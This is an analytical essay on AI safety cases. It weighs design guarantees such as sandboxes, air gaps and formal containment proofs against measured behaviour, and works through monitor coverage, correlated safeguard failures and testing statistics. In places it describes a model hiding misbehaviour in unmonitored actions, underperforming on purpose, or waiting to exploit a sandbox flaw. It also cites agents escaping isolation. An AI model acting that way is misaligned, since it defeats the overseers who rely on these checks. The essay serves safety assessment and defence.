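# Design guarantees and measured behaviour in AI safety arguments

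## Two kinds of claim in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been working out what one should look like for an AI system. Part of a safety case describes how the system was built, for example that it runs in a closed environment, has no network connection and is monitored. The rest reports what happened when the system ran. Both belong in a safety case, but they support different conclusions, and it is easy to offer a description of the design where the argument needs a measurement.

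*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to argue that the chosen means are sufficient. This suits a fast-changing technology, for which detailed rules would soon be out of date, but it depends heavily on the quality of the argument. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that preparing them can become mere paperwork.

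A safety case covers a system in a particular setting. In ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence defines it as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, adopted the ministry's definition in 2024 and applied it to a particular training or deployment context. A safety case for testing a model in a closed laboratory therefore does not support releasing the same model to customers.

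### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something a reviewer can inspect (a test result, a log, a design document), and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, distinguishes reasoning steps, which derive a claim from smaller claims, from evidential steps, which derive a claim directly from evidence. Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the smaller claims are. All the doubt then lies in the evidential steps, where reviewers judge whether the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as settled. Rushby calls this a radical proposal and is unsure that it is feasible.

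Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the most common notation. Rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold the strategy that links a claim to its subclaims, and circles refer to evidence. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks. The top claim of its safety case is that the tests will not damage any system outside the laboratory. The context names the model version, the laboratory and the dates. The strategy is to go through each route by which damage could get out, which gives two subclaims. The first is that the model under test has no internet access, and the evidence is the laboratory's network plan. The second is that staff do not carry harmful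 files out of the building, and the evidence is a trial in which a scanner checked 200 files and caught 48 of the 50 harmful ones. The tree also includes the assumption that there is no other way out.

If both subclaims and the assumption are true, the top claim follows. If someone then discovers that the laboratory shares a storage server with another team, the top claim loses its support even though both subclaims still hold. Rushby calls such a reason for doubt a "defeater", and the report recommends that reviewers search for defeaters systematically, because people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe.

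The two pieces of evidence in this tree differ in kind. The scanner trial shows a shortfall, since two harmful files got through. The network plan shows none, but only because plans do not record failures. Both appear as circles on the diagram. Adelard, a safety consultancy that makes software for drawing these trees, gives "the hardware reliability analysis report" and "interlock design documentation" as two examples of what this shape can represent. Using one shape for both is legitimate, since design documents are also evidence, but a reader cannot tell from the shape alone whether anyone observed anything. SCSC is explicit that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument.

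### Structural claims and behavioural evidence

A structural claim is a claim that the system's design makes something impossible or ensures that it will be caught. Most examples in AI safety come from four safeguards.

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the software inside can reach. The structural claim is that code the model writes and runs there cannot alter anything outside those limits. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, and the claim is that the model cannot send data out over a network, whatever it tries. A signed artifact is a file with a cryptographic signature showing who signed it and that it has not changed since. The claim is that nobody can swap or alter the file, such as the model's weights, without the signature check failing. A monitor is a person, program or model that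 inspects an AI system's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm or stop the system. The usual claim is that the monitor will detect harmful actions, and this claim is only partly structural.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints." The paper says that claims of this type call for inspection of the mechanism or validation by people trying to defeat it. It distinguishes such external limits from refusals that the model learned in training. "Cannot" is misleading when applied to a trained refusal. No engineer wrote the refusal line by line, so only observation can show how reliably it holds, and a claim about it is not structural in the sense used here.

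Behavioural evidence consists of observations of what a model or safeguard did, in tests or in use, with a count of trials. The count must include only trials that tested the property being claimed. Suppose a laboratory reports that in 400 test runs the model tried to open an outside connection three times and the sandbox blocked all three attempts. Those runs provide 400 trials of the model's inclination to try, but only three trials of the sandbox. If the model had never tried, the runs would provide no evidence about whether the sandbox works, however many there were.

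### "The model under test has no internet access"

A report on a dangerous test might naturally include a sentence like this. Readers need answers to three questions before relying on it, even though it sounds like a single fact.

1. The design question: would the design, if built as described, hold against this model?
2. The implementation question: does the system have that design and configuration now?
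3. The scope question: does the property that the design secures cover the harm at issue?

The sentence could describe several different designs. The test machine may have no network hardware. It may have a network card and a firewall that drops all outgoing traffic. Or it may be able to reach an internal server that fetches approved software from outside, in which case "no internet access" is shorthand. These designs differ in the size of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the argument does not check. The trusted base is small when there is no network hardware, but a firewall or an internal server adds a good deal of software, any of which may have flaws.

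The words "against this model" also matter, because an arrangement that would contain a model with no talent for finding software flaws may not contain one that is good at it. An argument that looked purely structural therefore depends partly on a measurement of the model's skill. Evidence on the design question can come from analysis, formal proof, or a red team, a group whose job is to break the safeguard. AISI cautions that a red team's failure to break the safeguard is evidence only if there are positive reasons to trust the search, such as a team with enough skill and incentive.

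An implementation check compares the laboratory as it stands with the description. It is a test or inspection showing that a design feature is in place and working on the system as it runs now. For example, someone can try to open a connection from inside the sandbox and record the date and result.

Auditors have for years tested a control's design separately from its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US audit standards, requires both tests for a company's financial controls. Under its *AS 2201*, the auditor determines whether a control would prevent or detect errors and fraud if staff operated it as prescribed, and separately whether it is operating as designed. The standard ranks testing methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them work, reading documents, and performing the control again. Under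 the standard, asking people is never enough by itself to show that a control is effective. By analogy, an engineer's assurance that the test machines are offline is the weakest evidence, and a fresh attempt to connect is the strongest. PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working. Similarly, one successful connection from a sandbox refutes the claim that it is offline, while one blocked attempt shows only that one route was closed at that moment.

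The scope question is the easiest to forget, because a claim can be true and still not help. Lack of internet access stops the model from attacking outside servers over the internet, but it does not protect other machines on the laboratory's own network. It also does not stop people from carrying files by hand, which TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes as the normal way to move data to and from an isolated machine. Nor does it stop the model from deliberately underperforming in the test or writing subtly flawed code that the laboratory later uses.

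The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), from the US standards institute NIST, has assessors determine whether security controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last phrase comes close to the scope question, because a firewall can be correctly installed and working while harm occurs by another route.

The three answers also go out of date for different reasons. A more capable model means the design question must be answered again, even if the laboratory has not changed. Any change of configuration does the same for the implementation question, and a new use for the model's output does so for the question of scope. Lee and colleagues list fine-tuning, retraining and expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate old evidence about an AI system, and all of these can happen several times in the life of one product. A statement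 about internet access is therefore hard to use without a date and a model version, even if it was true when written.

### The monitor as a mixed case

The claim that a monitor exists and receives the model's actions is structural. An engineer can check it by planting a harmless marked action and looking for it in the monitor's log. How much harm the monitor catches is a separate question that depends on coverage and recall. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that reaches the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful actions, among those that reach it, that the monitor flags.

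Suppose a monitor sees 95% of an AI agent's actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones it sees. If harmful actions are spread evenly across everything the agent does, the monitor flags 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of them. Now suppose half of the harmful actions fall within the 5% that the monitor never sees, whether by bad luck or because the model has worked out which actions go unrecorded. The monitor then flags only 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%, of the harmful actions, although its design and both original percentages are unchanged. So the share of all actions a monitor sees can be a poor guide to the share of harmful actions it sees, particularly when the model might choose where to misbehave. An alarm must also reach someone who acts on it in time, and neither percentage measures whether that happens.

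Design can guarantee coverage. If the architecture forces every action through one logged channel, coverage is complete by construction, though someone still has to check that no other channel exists. Recall is harder to guarantee by design. A simple program that blocks a fixed list of commands will catch every command on the list, but someone still has to establish how much harm the model could do with other commands. If the monitor is a person or another AI model making a judgement, its recall can't be worked out from the design. Someone has to measure it by showing the monitor known harmful actions and counting how many it catches.

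An imperfect monitor can still be worth having. The PCAOB accepts that a financial control can be effective without working perfectly every time. But an author who relies on an imperfect monitor needs some idea of how many misses the rest of the system can tolerate, which requires estimating how many there will be.

### Silent substitution

Silent substitution is the error of using a structural claim to support a claim that depends on a measurement, without saying so. Suppose an author claims in a safety case that staff would notice if an AI agent sabotaged the company's code, and gives as support that "a monitor reviews all agent actions". The support may be true, but it concerns only coverage, and the claim also depends on recall. If the author had added that nobody has measured recall, and explained why the case relies on the monitor's design instead, the argument might still be weak,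 but readers could see the weakness and judge it for themselves.

SCSC's list of common mistakes includes some related errors. One example puts "Interlocks fitted to machinery" at the top of the tree, where a claim about reduced risk should be. Another supports the claim that a factory press is acceptably safe only by stating that a safety cage surrounds its moving parts. A third cites "Plant design" as the evidence that a plant meets a requirement for layered defences. SCSC treats the cage and the plant design as leaps too large for the reader to follow, and recommends adding intermediate claims. For the press, the new claim is that the design sufficiently mitigates the hazard of trapped hands. This makes the reasoning clearer, but the cage is still at the bottom of the tree, and the tree doesn't record whether anyone inspected the cage or counted injuries. The example is only a teaching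 fragment, but it suggests that a clearer diagram can make a missing measurement easier to find without supplying it.

Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found logical fallacies at a significant frequency, though they were studying fallacies in general rather than this one.

Design is still as legitimate a form of support as measured behaviour. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing, declaring a system safe because its developer tested it shortly before release and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because the test planes did not crash. They also object to a published AI template that places test evidence directly beneath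 a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Lee and colleagues, on the other hand, describe a shift in AI safety cases from justifying a system by its design to justifying it by its behaviour, since developers discover what a model can do only after training it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the point about discovery after training applies to the model. A sandbox or a network is ordinary engineering, so arguments from design keep most of their strength there, though the safety case still has to address whether the design holds against this particular model.

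Design can sometimes make a measurement unnecessary. If a computer has no network hardware, nobody needs to estimate how often the model on it sends data over the internet, and checking the implementation is enough. This differs from silent substitution because the author explains why the measurement is unnecessary and names the assumption behind that explanation. *Containment Verification* (2026), which presents a method for proving that an AI agent stays within set limits, is a good example of this openness. It states as a limitation that its guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the boundary that the proof covers. For high-stakes uses, it recommends adding a sandbox and a human review of the small piece of code at the boundary. It also excludes truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the guarantee, because judging them requires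 interpreting the meaning of the AI's output, which the method deliberately avoids. A safety case that cites the proof can therefore drop the measurement of how often the agent takes a forbidden action through that boundary, but it still needs behavioural evidence on whether the agent deceives its users.

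## Statistical theory: what testing can show and how it combines with design

Safety engineers rely on design largely because testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe enough. Tests can show that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses or, if they run for longer, less than once in ten thousand. Reactors and aircraft must fail far less often than that, and no practical amount of testing can show that they do. Engineers therefore keep the critical part simple, put a second barrier behind it, or design the system so that a failure does little harm. How much confidence these measures add depends on the inputs used to calculate it.

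### How far testing reaches

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it runs n times without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

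After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. For an agent that performs 10,000 tasks a day, that record does not rule out 30 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean runs, and a single failure in those runs would raise the bound by more than half.

The rule also requires that the runs be independent of one another and resemble later use, and that someone recognise a failure when it happens. These conditions are all hard to meet in AI tests. A thousand prompts that are rewordings of twenty originals may provide closer to twenty trials' worth of evidence than a thousand, and a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently in later use.

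Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety benchmarks and finds them useful for common harms. If a model produced harmful output on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts would give a 95% chance of catching at least one case. For rare harms, a clean result provides little evidence. On a 520-prompt benchmark, it multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than half that by only 0.77. Kaur recommends better tests rather than more prompts. If a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on this kind of benchmark. Those success rates are illustrative, though, and a laboratory would have to establish its own.

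The classic results concern much lower failure rates. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from certain systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They also show that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it only a 50:50 chance of running another t hours without failure. For that observer, an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge could shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that knowledge. In their example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours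 and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it before testing.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they should expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so the number of trials is less of an obstacle for them, but extra copies don't make the trials more independent or more like real use.

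These limits apply only to claims of extreme reliability. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can exercise quickly. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though measuring it is unlikely to be practical in all cases. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that forbids assessors to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

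Littlewood and Strigini doubt that evidence about design can supply the missing orders of magnitude. If a development method has produced ten good systems out of ten, an observer with no other information should give the next one a probability of 11/12 of being good, leaving about an 8% chance that it is not. Proofs may contain errors, and they apply only to a description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini's more promising suggestion is to design the system's surroundings so that nobody needs ultra-high dependability from complex software. *Design for Validation* similarly recommends that a system's reliability not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. Perhaps the best argument for design is that it changes which quantity someone has to measure.

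*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that failed all ten trials of each step in a dangerous four-step task. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support, at 97.5% confidence, up to 169 attempts with at most a 1% chance that it completes the whole task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support only 10. A laboratory that wipes the sandbox after each failure, and makes sure that nothing carries over, can therefore justify many more attempts from the same forty trials. Both figures assume that success rates in the tests are at least as high as those in deployment, which the tests themselves cannot show.

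### An unchecked boundary

Suppose a laboratory runs an AI agent behind a network boundary that is designed to let nothing out, but nobody has checked this structural claim. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the boundary is open, perhaps because of a mistaken firewall rule. If it is open, the agent does something harmful through it on 5% of runs, and the monitor misses 20% of those acts. The risk of undetected harm is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 in 10,000 per run.

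Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of undetected events is one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects risk by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, and states that the formula assumes independent events. The average is correct even without independence, but the spread of outcomes depends on it. If the boundary were open or closed afresh on each run, there would most likely be zero, one or two undetected events. But all the runs share one configuration, so there is a 99% chance that the boundary is closed throughout and no such events occur, and a 1% chance that it is open throughout and the monitor misses about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 100 harmful acts.

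The figure of 100 holds only if nobody reacts to the alarms. With the boundary open, the monitor would also flag about 400 harmful acts, the first probably within a few dozen runs. If staff stop the system at the first alarm, and each act has the same 20% chance of being missed, the expected number of missed acts before the shutdown is 0.25. So a mediocre monitor helps a good deal against clustered harm, provided someone responds to its alarms and it does not miss the same kind of act every time.

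Because of clustering, ten thousand runs in one configuration test only once whether staff set up the boundary correctly. By the rule of three, the laboratory would need to inspect about 300 separately configured systems, and find no open boundaries, to support the 1% figure from inspections alone. Checking the boundary actually in use takes much less work. If a connection test would reveal an open boundary nine times out of ten, a pass reduces the chance of an open boundary from 1% to about 0.1%, and the risk per run to 1 in 100,000.

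An author who writes only that "the agent has no network access" has in effect set the 1% to zero. The product is then zero whatever the other numbers are, so nobody has a reason to measure them. This is silent substitution, and it lowers the calculated risk without changing the actual risk. Zero is also an odd probability to assign, because even a log full of outgoing traffic could not raise it under Bayes' rule.

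Littlewood and Strigini describe a more careful treatment of such assumptions. The assessor separately estimates how likely the assumption is to hold and, at the very least, counts the system as failed whenever it doesn't. In this example that gives a risk of 1%. The calculated figure of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times lower, and the author justifies the difference by measuring how often the agent misbehaves and how often the monitor misses it. Those measurements have to come from tests in which the boundary is open, or appears to be, because runs behind a closed boundary give little information about what the agent would do with an open one. All three numbers also have to apply to the same conditions. If the mistake that opened the boundary also disconnected the monitor, the monitor misses everything and the risk becomes 1 in 2,000.

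### A tested channel backed by a possibly perfect one

It can be legitimate to multiply a measured failure rate by the probability that a design is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, started from the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

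Call the main system A and the backup B. Leaving aside worn-out hardware, the argument runs as follows.

1. The reactor protection fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand, so it gives no information about whether A fails on a randomly chosen one. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

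If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the combined system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. The 1 in 100 expresses assessors' doubt about whether B is perfect, not how often B fails, and they may base it on analysis and proof as well as tests.

Step 4 does not work for two fallible channels. A demand on which one channel fails is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs suggested. The assessor therefore also needs to know how far the demands that are difficult for one channel are also difficult for the other, and usually doesn't know this.

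"Perfect" here means that B never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. A valid proof of correctness is good evidence of this but doesn't guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong. Assessors' doubts about the two channels may be connected. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, assessors have reason to doubt B too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, so the bound becomes roughly C plus the product. With a C of 1 in 100,000, which they consider plausible and conservative, the total in the example is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 reduces the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still about 1 in 100,000 because C has not changed.

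They extend the result to a simple monitor that watches a complicated system, which is closer to the AI case. A sandbox with a small trusted base or a short program that blocks a fixed list of commands could be a candidate for B. A language model that judges whether actions look harmful could not be one, because it is bound to miss some harmful actions.

Even a perfect monitor may check for the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection, which triggered a reset. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor worked exactly as specified but the reset blanked the pilots' displays during the stall. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between the monitored property and the real danger varies from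 case to case, so assessors should treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection.

### A model that searches for weak points

Unlike a reactor, a capable AI model might look for flaws in the systems that constrain it. Part of Littlewood and Rushby's argument still holds in that case. Step 2 already assumes that any flaw in B causes harm whenever A fails, so a clever model can do no worse than that assumption. And if the sandbox is perfect, the model has no flaw to find. A good structural claim therefore seems to have an advantage over a good test result, because a measured failure rate describes randomly chosen demands and may not hold when the model chooses its own.

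Step 4 is doubtful, however, because it assumes that A's failures are independent of whether B has a flaw. If A is the model's trained good behaviour and B is the sandbox, this assumption fails when the model behaves well until it finds a hole in the sandbox and then misbehaves. In the worst case, A is certain to fail if B is imperfect, and the bound rises from the product to the probability that B is imperfect. With the numbers above, and ignoring C, that is an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

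The worst case assumes that the model tries to escape, can find the flaw, and recognises it. If a laboratory could show that a model in a flawed sandbox would exploit the flaw only 10% of the time, the bound would be 1 in 1,000. Showing this requires behavioural evidence from tests in sandboxes with deliberate flaws. Without that evidence, a cautious author should claim no more confidence than the sandbox alone supports.

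*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers a similar difficulty, in which an adversary leaves a system looking normal until it is approved for use and interferes only afterwards. No test before approval can detect this, because there is nothing yet to observe. If nobody inspects the system after approval, the expected extra harm grows in proportion to the number of runs, and a stricter test does not reduce it. In simulated banking tasks, this interference added about two security violations for every four tasks.

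Singh's theorem assumes that an outside adversary has access to the system's inputs and can see when approval happens, and that nobody can withdraw the approval. Against an adversary that could see the monitor's rule, a live monitor that could revoke approval reduced violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 task opportunities, though the system also completed fewer tasks. So a failure rate measured before deployment needs to be backed by a safeguard that continues after deployment, such as ongoing observation or a restriction on what the adversary can reach.

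### Layers that fail together

When no single safeguard can reasonably be considered perfect, developers combine several imperfect ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they will fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many of them share failure modes.

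Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small overlap in what the layers miss can greatly raise the combined miss rate. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's misses come from a common cause that defeats every layer at once. That cause alone lets through 1% of harmful actions. In the other 99% of cases, each layer misses about 9.1%, and all three miss about 0.075%. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the independent figure.

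| Layers, each missing 10% | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fourth layer of the same kind adds almost no protection, because no number of layers can bring the total below 1%. Reducing the common cause would help more. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, notes that two barriers are less vulnerable to shared failures if they rely on different measurements, technologies, signal paths or power sources. For AI safeguards, this might mean using a monitor from a different developer, or a log that does not pass through the machine it records.

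Independence is itself a structural claim, and testing can't confirm it at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Independence is easier to test in AI monitors because they fail much more often. At miss rates of around 10%, joint misses are common enough to count.

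Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Each judge missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed 5.2%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%. In the simple model above, this overlap corresponds to a common cause behind nearly half of each judge's misses, although Yang could not tell whether the judges shared a weakness or the cases were just hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites findings that more capable models make more correlated errors, so the overlap may grow.

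A judge paired with a filter of fixed rules came much closer to independence. The filter alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted if their misses were independent. Yang also found that a layer's score on its own poorly predicted how much it added to other layers. An extra set of rules cut the filter's miss rate by about a fifth but did not help it catch any more of what three judges had missed.

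Nobody tried to defeat the safeguards in these tests, and Yang says clearly that the figures are not worst-case. The filter's miss rate rose to 52.9%, even without an attacker, on a set of actions that the rules were not written for. By the rule of three, an author claiming that three layers together miss no more than 0.1% of harmful actions would need to test about 3,000 known harmful actions and find that none got past all three layers. Those actions would also have to resemble the ones the model might choose.

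## Formal proofs that an AI agent stays within bounds

If a safeguard is simple enough, its developers can try to prove that it works. In formal verification, they write down exactly what a program must never do and prove mathematically that no input can make it do that. A computer checks every step of the proof. For an AI agent, the program they verify is the ordinary software between the model and the outside world. A proof about that software is the strongest form of structural claim, but it depends on assumptions that it does not check. Most of the faults that testers have found in verified software were in those assumptions.

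### How the proof works

An AI model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. It produces a request, which software called an agent framework carries out. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney prove a property of the framework without assuming anything about the model's intentions. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the model as a procedure with no code inside that may return any value of a fixed type called Action. Dafny therefore accepts a proof only if it holds for every action the type allows.

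The method was applied to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four types of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside its assigned folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. If the model outputs a request for a file outside the folder, the framework does nothing, and the refusal counts in the proof as a step with no outside effect.

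Each step starts with the framework in some state s. The model emits an action a. The framework then produces an event e (an outside effect, or none) and moves to a new state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true of exactly the acceptable steps. The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple abstract one, M, and a detailed one, I, each with its own version of the policy. The theorem has two premises.

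1. For every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, every step of M satisfies Π_M.
2. M and I start in matching states. Whenever their states match and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

These premises imply that Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds at every step i for any model, regardless of its skill or motives. By the second premise, M has a run that uses the actions the model emitted and matches I's run step by step. By the first, every step of M's run is acceptable, so every step of I's run is acceptable too.

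### What the proof leaves unchecked

The theorem is about I, a mathematical description. Applying it to a running agent requires the earlier assumption that no outside effect bypasses the interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They argue that, unlike assumptions about a model's character, this one does not weaken as models improve, because it concerns ordinary code. A model's capability does not affect whether another route exists, but a more capable model is more likely to find one, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Someone therefore still has to search for other routes, and search harder as models improve.

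The rest of the trusted base consists of the policy, the rules for matching M to I, Dafny's checker and compiler, and the small piece of code that turns the model's raw output into an action. The description omits timing, hardware and programs running at the same time, so no proof connects it to the running software in those respects. Moon and Varshney ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test is a useful check on the compiler, but it could not have revealed a breach of effect exclusivity, because an effect that bypassed the interface would not have appeared in the record.

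A valid proof can also fail to restrict what an agent does. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications and proofs, then ran three automatic checks on each result, two of them meant to catch specifications that were too weak. In one of their four runs, an empty rule passed all three checks. The agent in that run read documents from an approved list, but the policy template had no field for documents, and the language model left the field for tool calls blank. The rule required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, which was true only because no tool calls were ever recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, even though it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

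The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. As Moon and Varshney acknowledge, if one permitted action is to run any command the model writes, the proof shows little more than that the agent ran commands. Many coding agents need such an action, so most of their protection has to come from the sandbox they run in.

### Empirical, distributional and universal guarantees

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the inputs that someone tested, a distributional guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every value of the action type. If S(γ) is the set of adversarial scenarios about which a guarantee γ makes a claim, then

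S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

The paper classifies red teaming, monitoring and control protocols as empirical. (A control protocol is a fixed arrangement of restrictions, monitors and reviews meant to prevent harm even if the model is untrustworthy.) Training methods can reach the distributional level if their assumptions hold. The paper classifies only containment verification as universal. It classifies ordinary sandboxes as empirical because engineers audit them without proving them correct. As an example, it cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

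This ranking makes sense for a single property, but it does not measure confidence. A universal proof, like a possibly perfect backup system, supports no more confidence than assessors have in its assumptions. A safety case that cites a universal guarantee therefore needs separate evidence for effect exclusivity, much of which will be empirical. The methods also address different properties, since a red team can look for deception, which is outside the scope of containment verification.

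### The case for not relying on behaviour

The argument for accepting these limits is that the alternatives are worse. Moon and Varshney point out that nobody can formally verify a model's learned behaviour, and that the assumptions behind other methods have failed in experiments. Hidden harmful behaviour has survived safety training, and models' written reasoning has not always reflected how they reached their answers. Older industries have devices that work even when the main system fails. A reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever the cause.

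In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues made a broader version of this argument. They noted that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They also compared AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and deeper engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

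Their proposal has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI took a given action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. This is more ambitious than containment verification, whose policy restricts actions rather than outcomes. A rule that no customer may be ruined needs a world model because it depends on what happens after a transfer, whereas a rule that an agent may not transfer more than $1,000 can be checked without one.

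In 2024, writing proofs was slow and expensive even for simple programs. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would speed it up, and it has. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions a complete, computer-checkable proof of the theorem, 13 million lines long, written by Anthropic's model Claude. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. Language models also wrote Moon and Varshney's proofs. But faster proof-writing doesn't make it easier to know whether a world model is accurate or whether a specification captures what people want, and most of the criticism is about those two parts.

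### Objections about the world, specifications and content

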